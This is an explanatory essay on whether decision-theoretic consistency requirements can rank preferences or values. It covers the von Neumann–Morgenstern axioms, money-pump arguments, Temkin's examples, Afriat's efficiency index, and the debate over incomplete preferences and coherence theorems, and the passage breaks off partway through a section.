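# Can consistency requirements rank preferences or values as better or worse?

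## What consistency asks of preferences, and what it would mean to rank them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Standard decision theory places almost no limits on what an agent may want, but it requires the agent's preferences to be consistent. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should not prefer water to tea. Some philosophers have hoped that such requirements can also show some preferences or values to be better than others. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what exactly the requirements are and what "better" could mean.

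### Preferences, gambles and the four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It has the form "agent A prefers X to Y", which is a different claim from "X is better than Y". An agent that finds X and Y equally good is indifferent between them. All of an agent's preferences make up its preference system.

The agent compares outcomes, such as a holiday in Cardiff, and gambles, which attach a probability to each of several outcomes. The prizes of a gamble can themselves be gambles. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a wiki page on an online forum about rationality, defines a gamble as either an outcome or a probability distribution over finitely many gambles.

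Gambles matter because they reveal how strong a preference is, which a bare ordering does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of options, numbered 2 and 4 in one pair and 0 and 5 in the other. A coin toss over the first pair averages 3, and over the second 2.5. But if the numbers record only an order, these averages are meaningless, because the top option could equally be numbered 10, which would raise the second average to 5.

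Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the gamble and getting Bangkok for certain. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok gets 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

This procedure assumes that she treats gambles in an orderly way. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions for this, which are usually stated as four axioms.

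- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who can have soup or salad wants the soup, wants the salad, or doesn't mind. The axiom rules out having no view at all.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. This is the rule about tea, coffee and water.
- Independence: a preference between two gambles does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Suppose you prefer apple pie to ice cream, and a coin toss will decide dessert, with fruit salad on tails whatever you say. Then you should ask for pie on heads, since tails brings the same thing either way.
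- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ordering, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain. People who say that no small reward could justify a risk of death will still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

The four are consistency requirements because they govern how preferences must fit together without mentioning what the options are. A substantive requirement, such as "Never prefer more pain to less", specifies some particular thing that an agent must, or must not, prefer or treat as different.

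Philosophers disagree about the axioms. One argument for them is that a trader could drain money from someone who violates transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to the idea that the resulting theory describes all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

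### What the theorem proves and what it leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms has a utility function. This is an assignment of a number u to each outcome such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

where the gamble L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The converse holds too. Write any numbers you like next to a finite list of outcomes, prefer gambles by their expected number, and your preferences will satisfy all four axioms.

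The traveller shows roughly how the proof runs. Continuity guarantees that every destination between her worst and her best has a matching gamble between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Independence permits a swap of Bangkok for its matching gamble wherever Bangkok turns up as a prize. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam therefore becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff (half of three quarters) and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. The same treatment boils down any gamble, however complicated, to a single chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam as the alternative. She prefers the gamble with the larger chance, and that chance is its expected utility. (The proof also assumes that she cares about overall chances and not about how many stages the gamble has.)

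Utility numbers therefore summarise preferences that a person already has. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes realists, who think utility measures something psychological, such as strength of desire, from constructivists, who think it is a convenient way of writing preferences down. For constructivists, saying that an option has more utility for someone means only that she prefers it, so its higher utility can't be a reason for her to prefer it.

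The theorem also leaves the scale partly open. If u represents an agent's preferences, then so does

u′ = a·u + b, with a positive,

and no other function does. Setting a = 4 and b = 1 turns the traveller's 0, 3/4 and 1 into 1, 4 and 5. Celsius and Fahrenheit stand in the same relation. Comparisons of gaps survive the change: Bangkok's lead over Amsterdam is three times Cardiff's lead over Bangkok on both scales. Statements about absolute amounts do not survive, because the zero point and the unit are up to whoever does the measuring.

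Suppose a second traveller has exactly the same preferences, down to the three-quarters gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that one of them might still be thrilled to go to Cardiff while the other considers it only the least bad option. Without further assumptions, there is no answer to which traveller gets more out of going.

The axioms leave open which outcomes an agent prefers, just as they leave open the scale of its utility function. Given a finite list of ways the world could go, one agent might care only about how many paperclips each contains, and another only about how many happy people. With those counts as their utility functions, both agents satisfy every axiom.

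If a preference system satisfies the axioms, so does the system that reverses every preference in it, with −u as its utility function. So if an agent that wants everyone happy satisfies the axioms, an agent with the opposite preferences, which wants everyone miserable, does too. An agent that is indifferent between all options also satisfies them, with a constant utility function. The statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 proved a similar theorem for choices where the probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs, did require that the agent prefer at least one option to another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that condition as arguably structural, meaning that the proof needs it but rationality doesn't require it.

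The reversal argument shows only that these four axioms, as stated, cannot distinguish a system from one with the reverse preferences. It does not cover stronger consistency requirements, and it rests on the assumption that everyone already agrees on which outcomes count as different.

### Hume's finger

The idea that reason cannot judge our ends is much older than the theorem. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no error of reason, and neither does someone who prefers what he admits is his lesser good. Hume argued that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything, so it cannot be mistaken. He accepted that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work, but he thought that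 even then the fault lies in the belief.

John Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), separates two positions that descend from this. An extreme Humean believes that no preference can be irrational and adds no further requirement. A moderate Humean agrees about each individual preference but holds that some combinations are irrational. Suppose the man who prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger also prefers a scratched finger to a lost hat, and a lost hat to the end of the world. His preferences now run in a circle, and the moderate Humean objects to the combination without objecting to any one of the three.

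Moderates accept two constraints on preferences: they must be consistent, and preferences about means must fit preferences about ends. If A brings about a result you prefer to the result of B, and you have no preference between A and B for their own sake, it is irrational to prefer B. Broome himself doubts that the moderate position is stable, for reasons that depend on how finely outcomes are described.

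Most decision theory is Humean in this broad sense. Donald Hubin, in *What's Special about Humeanism*, calls Humeanism the theory to beat, and perhaps the default position, and says some form of it underlies the accounts of rationality that dominate the social sciences and decision theory. Thoma points out that if some ends are irrational in themselves, expected utility theory is at best an incomplete theory of practical rationality. An anti-Humean can accept all four axioms and still hold that rationality requires more.

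### What "ranking" could mean

Someone who claims that consistency ranks preference systems may have any of three claims in mind, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The modest claim is that consistency divides the systems into those that satisfy the requirements and those that do not. If the axioms are sound, this is true by definition. It ranks the systems only as pass or fail, without ordering those within each group.

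A more ambitious claim is that some inconsistent systems are further from consistency than others. Work on belief offers a model for this claim. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, begins by objecting that the standard theory of degrees of belief distinguishes only perfect coherence from everything else, although no human is perfectly coherent. Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that small failures are better than large ones because degrees of belief that are closer to rational are generally more accurate and guide action better.

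We could score preferences similarly, by counting how many an agent would have to change to become consistent, or by measuring how much money a clever trader could take from it. These two scores can disagree. An agent with one circle in its preferences that loses it a thousand dollars a round does better on the first score, but worse on the second, than an agent with fifty circles that each lose it a cent. A deeper difficulty is that only half of Staffel's reason applies to preferences. Beliefs can be more or less accurate because there is a world for them to match. Whether preferences have anything to match is part of the dispute over moral realism, the view that there are facts about what is good or right that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

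Every consistent system gets full marks on any score based only on consistency, so a torturer with consistent preferences would score higher than a kind nurse whose preferences about her holidays are slightly inconsistent.

Ranking values means claiming that some consistent systems are better than others. This claim needs a standard on which those systems differ, and the axioms cannot be that standard because every consistent system satisfies them in full. Utility numbers cannot provide one either. Suppose one possible world has a million paperclips and ten happy people, and another has ten paperclips and a million happy people. The paperclip agent assigns the first world 1 and the second 0, while its rival does the reverse. By each agent's utility function, it is better that that agent gets its way. Adding the scores does not break the tie, because the scale factor a is arbitrary and multiplying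 either function by a thousand would make that agent the winner.

The standard for ranking preferences could be the agent's own. A smoker who wants cigarettes but wishes he didn't can rank his present preferences below others he might have had. But that ranking is his, and a contented paperclip agent would rank its present preferences highest. An onlooker can judge by her own preferences, as people often do, but this only adds another set of preferences to the comparison. Agents with different utilities might instead bargain to agree on a standard that each has reason to accept. If moral realism is true, there is also a standard that doesn't depend on any agent's preferences, and anyone who wants to derive it from consistency has to show that the consistency requirements lead to it.

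For any kind of preference system, we can ask whether a consistency requirement excludes the system, whether it determines which of the clashing preferences to give up, and whether it ranks the systems that remain. Auditing a ledger raises similar questions. If the entries do not add up to the stated total, there is a mistake somewhere, but the mismatch alone does not show which entry is wrong. Even if they do add up, that does not show whether the money was well spent.

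An extreme Humean answers no to all three questions. A moderate Humean answers yes to the first in at least some cases, and needs a separate argument for each of the other two. When an argument appears to produce a ranking, its premises are worth checking for a substantive requirement. For example, a rule against preferring misery to happiness would rank the two mirror-image agents, but only because the rule mentions misery.

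## Preferences that run in a circle

If consistency can condemn any preference system, it should be able to condemn one that runs in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates such a system with a job offer from 1955. A candidate could have any of three contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

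Suppose someone prefers A to B because A brings more prestige for only slightly less money, and prefers B to C for the same reason. She also prefers C to A, because C pays much more. Each preference makes sense by itself, but together they violate the transitivity axiom.

### The money pump

Suppose she holds A and the dean charges $1 for every change of contract. She prefers C to A, so she pays $1 for C. She prefers B to C, so she pays another dollar for B. She prefers A to B, so she pays a third dollar to return to A. She now has the contract she started with and $3 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. In Gustafsson's version, the dean charges $20 a trade and makes $60 a round. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave the agent worse off by its own preferences.

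This candidate treats each trade as if it were the last. If the dean knows what is coming and she doesn't, her loss may only show that he is better informed. So suppose she knows about all three trades in advance and reasons backwards from the end. If she held B, she would pay to return to A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave her with A and $3 poorer, and she would rather keep C. The first trade now gets her C for $1, which she prefers to A. She accepts it and refuses the next trade, so the pump fails.

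### A pump for people who look ahead

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a way to exploit even an agent who reasons backwards, using an exploiter who persists when she turns him down. But his argument relied on the strong assumption that she would keep trusting her own judgement even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed that assumption, and Gustafsson's book uses their version.

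The dean tells the candidate, who holds A, that he will make up to three offers and that the meeting ends as soon as she accepts one.

1. She can pay him $1 and keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange A for C, also free.

If she turns down all three, she keeps A and pays nothing.

She reasons backward from the last offer. If she were offered C, she would take it, because she prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore get her C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept B. This means that refusing to pay the dollar would get her B. She prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so she pays the dean to keep a contract that she already had and that he had no power to take away.

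This version assumes less about her. It doesn't assume that she would trust herself after a mistake, because every choice the reasoning recommends ends the meeting. Suppose she could reach the offer of C without making a mistake. She would accept C, which would make it a mistake to have turned down B. So she can only reach that offer by making a mistake. Now suppose she could reach the offer of B without a mistake. She would accept B, since turning it down would be a mistake, and that makes it a mistake to have refused to pay the dollar.

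The same construction works on a circle of any length. Gustafsson also raises the price the agent pays above $1,000,000 by including more offers, provided that adding a penny to both options doesn't change which one she prefers.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which in plain words are:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- Someone who prefers A to B would pay some amount, however small, to have A instead of B.
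- The candidate looks ahead, and expects to choose rationally as long as she has made no mistake.
- What it is rational to choose now depends only on what she can still reach, and not on offers that have passed.
- The dean's series of offers is possible.
- If a set of preferences would force someone to be irrational in one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation.

Completeness is not on the list, so the argument also covers people who cannot compare every pair of options.

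### Sticking to a plan

The candidate could decide before the meeting to refuse every offer. If she sticks to this plan, she keeps A and the dean gets nothing. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this reply in *Money-Pump Arguments* and rejects them all, though some of his answers are better than others.

In the simplest version, she follows the plan and turns down C when the dean offers it, even though she prefers it to A, all things considered. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. Her defender can point out that the plan saved her a dollar. But by the time the dean offers C, she is choosing only between A and C, and her choice no longer affects the dollar.

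Perhaps making the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer prefers C to A. Then she avoids the pump by giving up her circular preferences, in line with the argument's conclusion. Or perhaps making the plan leaves her unable to break it. Gustafsson replies that this gives her an extra option, binding herself to the plan, which the dean's original series of offers did not include. If we add that option, we can also charge enough for it that she won't use it.

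In a more promising version, she cares about keeping to her plans. Some philosophers describe this as a preference about her preferences, but Gustafsson argues that anything she cares about belongs in her description of the outcomes. "C, having broken my plan" is then a different outcome from C, and she can prefer A to it without conflict. He answers that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for making it have gone. He acknowledges that this substantially restricts what people may prefer, and that a purely formal decision theory would not impose such a restriction.

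This concession is important because the money pump works against a candidate who values keeping to her plans only with a substantive requirement. Without one, anyone whose preferences seem to run in a circle could escape the pump by describing the outcomes more finely.

(In the remaining version, she follows a plan only when she doesn't prefer to break it. This doesn't help her here, because she does prefer C.)

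Another philosopher, Arif Ahmed, has proposed a related rule, which is to avoid, where possible, any option that could lead to a result you would have rejected if you could choose from all the results. "A with a dollar missing" is such a result, since A itself is better, so under this rule she should not pay. Gustafsson responds with a lottery in which the candidate has an equal chance of receiving A, B or C. After the draw, the dean will offer to exchange her contract for the one she prefers to it, at a price of $2. If her preferences are strong enough, she will accept whichever contract she draws, exchanging C for A, A for B, or B for C. She will therefore still have an equal chance of each contract, but be $2 poorer. Before the draw, the dean offers not to propose the exchange if she pays $1. Whether or not she pays, she can expect a result worse than the lottery with no payment. Ahmed's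 rule therefore gives her no reason to avoid one option rather than the other, and she pays $1 to avoid losing $2.

Whether planning is a good reply depends mostly on the assumption that past offers don't matter to present choices. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an unsigned web essay, rejects that assumption because in some decision problems people do better by letting the unreachable parts of the problem influence them. The planner in the dean's office does do better, since she leaves with A and all her money. But she does so by refusing to act on her preference for C over A when acting on it would cost her money.

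### Is it irrational to be exploitable?

The candidate might reply that she has never met a dean like this and doesn't expect to. Richard Pettigrew has made this objection, and Derek Parfit pointed out that circular preferences could also have good effects. These would be good answers if the money pump were meant to predict how much she will lose. But Gustafsson argues that whether someone is rational cannot depend on whom she happens to meet, so one possible dean is enough for the argument to work.

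Circular preferences can be compared to a lock that any key opens. It is a bad lock even in a town without burglars, although replacing it there may not be worth the money. Someone who thinks rationality means doing well in the world as it is will reject Gustafsson's last assumption, and the money pump will then show only that circular preferences carry a risk.

Another objection to circular preferences involves neither a dean nor money. Suppose the candidate can sign any one of the three contracts. Whichever she signs, she would rather have signed another, so the preferences that are supposed to guide her choice count against every option she has. This is hard to dismiss as a practical problem, since it doesn't depend on anyone else. On balance, the case against circular preferences is good, although it is not a proof from the axioms.

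### Circles that look reasonable

Some philosophers think that circular preferences can be a reasonable response to some unusual situations. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990) gives the best-known example. A man wears a device that gives him a constant electric current, controlled by a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each time he turns it up by one, he gets $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. But as White (2017) describes the case, he would be in so much pain at 1,000 that he would give back all $10,000,000 to turn the device off. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000.

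Quinn advised him to choose a sensible stopping point in advance and then keep to it. MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, goes further and argues that it is not irrational to have such preferences or to choose based on them. Procrastination is an everyday version of the problem. Putting off work on a book for one more day makes no noticeable difference to the book, but someone who does this every day will never write it.

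The self-torturer's preferences are easy to sympathise with, but they depend on the doubtful assumption that neighbouring settings feel exactly the same. If all neighbouring settings did, 0 would feel the same as 1,000. So some steps must change how he feels, even if he can't detect the change by comparing one setting with the next. Gustafsson discusses a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She can tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three.

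A calculation in dollars supports the same conclusion. The self-torturer would give up $10,000,000 to be rid of the pain, so the total harm of the 1,000 steps is equivalent to losing at least that much. That averages at least $10,000 a step, so at least one step does him harm that equals or outweighs the $10,000 it pays. This calculation assumes that the harms of the individual steps add up to the total harm. Defenders of the circle will deny that, but then they need to explain where the rest of the pain comes from.

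Larry Temkin has used similar series to question whether "better than" itself is transitive. One series starts with two years of excruciating torture. Slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long seems worse, and each further change of the same kind seems to make things worse again. After enough changes, the pain is only a mild discomfort, like a sore fingernail, that lasts throughout an enormously long life. Yet most people would choose the sore fingernail over the torture.

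Temkin also discusses a circle of three populations. In Gustafsson's version, population A has many people with excellent lives. A+ adds a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Z contains the same people as A+, all with lives barely worth living, but the worst-off do slightly better than in A+ and total well-being is higher. Many people prefer A to Z, Z to A+, and A+ to A.

A serious objection to the population pump is that nobody could offer the same extra people at different stages if people could only have come into existence through the exact chain of causes that actually produced them. Gustafsson finds this view of identity implausible. We don't think that a person could only have died in the way she actually will, and he sees no reason to treat her birth differently.

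Temkin's examples show that thoughtful people can reach a circular ranking through judgements that each look right. But plausible judgements can conflict. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. The examples are much better evidence that one of the judgements is hard to give up than that we should keep them all.

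### Where to break the circle

Suppose the candidate accepts that her preferences over the contracts have to change. Giving up any one of the three is enough.

| Preference she gives up | Order she is left with, best first |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

In each case, transitivity requires her to reverse the preference she gives up. For example, if she keeps A over B and B over C, she must now prefer A to C. All three resulting orders are consistent, but each ranks a different contract first. The axioms give her no reason to choose one order over another.

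A vote would not help either. If each order gets one vote, A beats B by two to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one, so the majority's preferences form the same circle she was trying to get rid of. This pattern goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Gustafsson mentions that a committed democrat who always sides with the majority would end up with circular preferences in this way.

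She could instead give up the preference she would pay the least to act on. This rule is reasonable, but it isn't one of the axioms, and her strongest preference might be the foolish one.

The self-torturer has many more options, because his circle contains 1,001 preferences and dropping any one of them makes a different setting his favourite. If he drops his preference for 0 over 1,000, he will consistently prefer to turn the dial all the way up. If he drops his preference for 21 over 20, his favourite becomes 20, but he then ranks 1,000 above 21, because he has kept all the steps in between. A sensible order would rise to 20 and fall steadily after it, but he would have to reverse 980 preferences to get there, so the smallest change that makes his preferences consistent isn't always a good one.

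### Measuring how circular someone's choices are

Economists have a standard way of grading departures from consistency. In 1973 Sydney Afriat proposed an index that uses only what a shopper bought and what it cost. If another basket would have cost less than she spent, we infer that she prefers the one she bought. Preferences inferred this way can run in a circle.

Suppose apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and a shopper buys four apples and one orange. The next week apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and she buys one apple and four oranges. She spends $9 each time, when the other week's basket would have cost $6. So her first purchase suggests she prefers the basket with more apples, and her second suggests the opposite.

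To calculate the index, we make the test more lenient. We now infer a preference only if the other basket would have cost less than some fraction e of what she spent. The index is the largest e at which the circle disappears. Here we infer both preferences whenever

6 < 9e, that is, whenever e is above 2/3,

so her index is 2/3. A shopper whose choices contain no circle scores 1.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a score below 1 as a sign that the shopper spends more than she needs to reach her utility targets. Many economists say more loosely that someone who scores 0.8 wastes 20% of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste only makes sense relative to some goal, and no utility function fits her choices exactly. In his example, a shopper scores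 0.8 and spends $1 on each of two occasions. If she had bought each basket on the other occasion, she would have paid $1.30 for the same goods, a saving of 35%. The index therefore mismeasures waste even if her only goal is to buy the same two baskets.

The index also doesn't reliably show which of two people is more consistent. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who each have the same two sets of tastes. With one set, they spend 90% of their budget on one good, and with the other, they spend 90% on the other good. Alice follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every time. Alice seems much more consistent, but both score 0.8 because the index measures how much leniency it takes to break a circle at its weakest link, regardless of how often someone's choices form one.

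The score also depends on the prices the shopper faces, so the same unstable tastes can receive different scores in different shops. *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index* (Murphy and Banerjee, 2015) showed that the score can equal 1 even when the choices violate the consistency conditions. The score has no natural pass mark. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons", because statisticians are used to that number.

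A better index might fix some of these problems. Echenique and two colleagues have proposed one based on how much money a trader could extract from the shopper, although he thinks there may be no single number that captures every way of being irrational. But any index that uses only prices and quantities will be unaffected by what the goods are. The score would still be 2/3 if the apples and oranges swapped names, or if they were replaced with bandages and thumbscrews at the same prices and in the same quantities.

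## Preferences with gaps

Circular preferences include at least one preference too many, but people can also break the axioms by having too few. In some choices they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent, which violates completeness. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) gives the example of someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law would pay better and poetry would be more fulfilling, but she has no precise way of trading money against fulfilment, so she prefers neither career to the other.

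### The small-improvement test

Suppose someone has no preference between a job in law and one in poetry. She prefers law with a $1,000 bonus to law without it, but she still has no preference between poetry and law with the bonus. If she had been indifferent between the original jobs, the bonus would have made her prefer law, just as an extra dollar in one of two jars holding ten dollars each would make her prefer that jar. So she wasn't indifferent, and philosophers call her lack of preference a preferential gap.

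The philosopher Joseph Raz called this resistance to small improvements the "mark of incommensurability". Gustafsson explains why a gap needs a mark like this. If someone satisfied all the axioms and we relabeled each of her indifferences as a gap, she would be no easier to exploit than before. The difference between indifference and a gap therefore matters only if a gap can remain when one of the options changes slightly.

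A large enough bonus may still produce a preference. The economist Robert Aumann described someone choosing between cocoa and a lottery over coffee and tea. She prefers the cocoa when coffee is the likely prize, and the lottery when tea is. In between, there may be a range of probabilities at which she has no preference, and no exact point at which she is indifferent. The traveller had such a point, which gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4, but if she has none, we can't assign cocoa a single utility.

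Some hard choices are surely hard only because the person doesn't yet know her own preference, and more thought or information would resolve them. The would-be lawyer's choice may be one of these. But she could also know everything about both careers and still have no rate at which to exchange money for fulfilment. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler 2025) traces gaps to conflicts between utility functions that a person considers reasonable. In her case, one function ranks law first and another ranks poetry first, while both rank the bonus above no bonus.

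van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, treat the test as one of three related arguments and derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal a gap. They also argue that the pattern threatens rational choice only if the person's preferences are complete. This makes sense: with complete preferences, having no preference means being indifferent, and someone indifferent between poetry and both versions of the law job cannot consistently prefer one version to the other. With a gap, there is no such clash.

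### A pump that she can refuse

Suppose she holds the law job with the bonus. A trader offers to exchange it for the poet's life. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. He then offers to exchange the poet's life for the law job without the bonus, and she may accept again for the same reason. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the job she started with and $1,000 less, although she knew about both offers in advance. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

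Unlike the candidate who faced the dean's offers in the pump against circular preferences, the would-be lawyer can turn down either offer without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and thinks it a poor scheme for making money, since the trader might end up merely exchanging a poet's life for a law job with a bonus. But reasoning backwards doesn't protect the would-be lawyer, because she has no preference at the last step and so may be unable to predict what she will choose there.

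The pump therefore shows that she might lose, which is much weaker than showing that her preferences make her lose.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on the risks of advanced AI have often cited "coherence theorems". These are supposed to prove that any agent we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. He went through the results that people cite:

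| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy the four axioms | It does not concern dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results from different axioms | They do not concern dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | A bettor can guarantee an agent a loss exactly when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or when it revises them in the wrong way | They constrain beliefs and not preferences |
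| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It constrains beliefs and not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that gaps in preferences lead to losses, because it connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies. But it cannot show this, because it applies only to agents without gaps.

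Money pumps might supply the missing argument for completeness, but they rest on assumptions that someone can reject, so they aren't theorems. Other requirements also depend on completeness, since Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. His pump against circular preferences does not, but ruling those out doesn't establish transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and has a gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

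Such a person can behave strangely by paying to avoid having more options. Suppose she can take C for free or pay a penny for A. If she takes C, she can then upgrade to B for a penny, and then to A for another. She foresees that she would accept both upgrades and end up paying two pence for A, so she pays the single penny now. If there were no upgrades and A were also free, she might take C. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that she never settles for something worse than another result she could have had.

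Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Several critics replied that the theorems and the money pumps together make the case for expected utility, whatever they are called. For the would-be lawyer, the important question is whether she can keep the gap in her preferences and still avoid the loss.

### Never take less than you turned down

Thornley proposed a rule for people like her, which is never to choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, she can exchange the law job and its bonus for poetry, but if she is then offered the law job without the bonus, she must refuse it, so she stays a poet and loses nothing. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she has no preference between poetry and that job.

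The rule never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she reasons backwards. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule would conflict with her preferences if it forbade Y for being worse than X while she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, and kept X.

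If she doesn't know which offers are coming, the proof fails. She may give up X for what looks like a fair exchange and later find only worse options left. Thornley blames such losses on her ignorance rather than her preferences. That is reasonable in an argument about rationality, but less reassuring to someone predicting how agents will fare when they don't know the offers in advance. Thornley later became less confident that predictions about artificial agents should assume such knowledge.

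One critic of Thornley offered to complete the agent's preferences by swapping goods the agent couldn't compare, in whichever direction helped to build a money pump. The agent, having no preference, would presumably not object, and the complete class theorem would then apply. This would work against an agent that accepts every trade it has no preference against. But an agent with no preference between two things can also refuse to swap them, and the rule determines which swaps it refuses.

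The same critic compared agents with gaps to a rock, which avoids dominated strategies only because it doesn't want anything. The comparison doesn't fit most of these agents. For example, an agent could have many gaps because it has no rate of exchange between apples and bananas, yet always want more of both and work hard to get them.

### Choices that depend on the past

Suppose two people must each choose between poetry and the plain law job. One has just given up a law job with a bonus, and the other never had one to give up. They have the same preferences and options, yet the rule forbids only the first person to take the plain law job. Gustafsson objects that the lost bonus is a sunk cost, which should no longer affect the first person's choice.

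He argues that the mistake is the first exchange. Making both exchanges is irrational, because she pays for something she could have kept. If nothing is wrong with her beliefs or preferences, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. The second cannot be, since by then she has no preference between her two options, so the first must be. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what someone actually does later, so the first exchange is irrational even if she then stays a poet.

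That conclusion is hard to accept. She could rationally exchange law for poetry if the trader were going to make only the first offer. Adding a second offer is supposed to make the same exchange irrational, even though she can refuse that offer and may be certain that she will. Gustafsson replies that his argument assumes nothing about what she expects to do. But this makes the conclusion stranger, because it means that her certainty that she will never take the loss makes no difference.

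The sunk-cost objection also loses some force when we compare her with someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. He would rather leave, so his past spending makes him act against his present preference. The rule never requires her to do that, because it uses the past only to settle choices that her preferences leave open. In this respect she is also better off than the candidate who planned to refuse every offer from the dean, since that plan required the candidate to turn down a contract she preferred.

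The rule's dependence on the past still has drawbacks. She has to remember what she has turned down, and an onlooker who knows only her preferences and her present options can't tell which choices the rule permits. Anyone who thinks that rational choices must depend only on what can still happen will reject the rule. But that is an assumption about how to choose over time. Completeness doesn't include it, and an agent with gaps need not accept it. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money-pump arguments against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

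Other critics worried that as the list of things an agent has turned down grows, the rule might forbid so much that the agent ends up behaving as if it had complete preferences. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay, because it could equally have set off for the water.

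Under Petersen's version of the rule, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and chooses any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events occur along the way. A further result covers agents that don't know what decisions lie ahead. If no new options appear, the past doesn't fill in any gaps. If new options do appear, the number of options that the agent cannot compare with one another permanently limits how much the past can fill in.

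### Would an agent want to fill its gaps?

Even if a gap doesn't have to lead to a loss, an agent might do better without it. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue this in *Why Not Subagents?*, using the example of two friends who share a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, while David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. They swap their current pizza for another only if both prefer it. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of those two.

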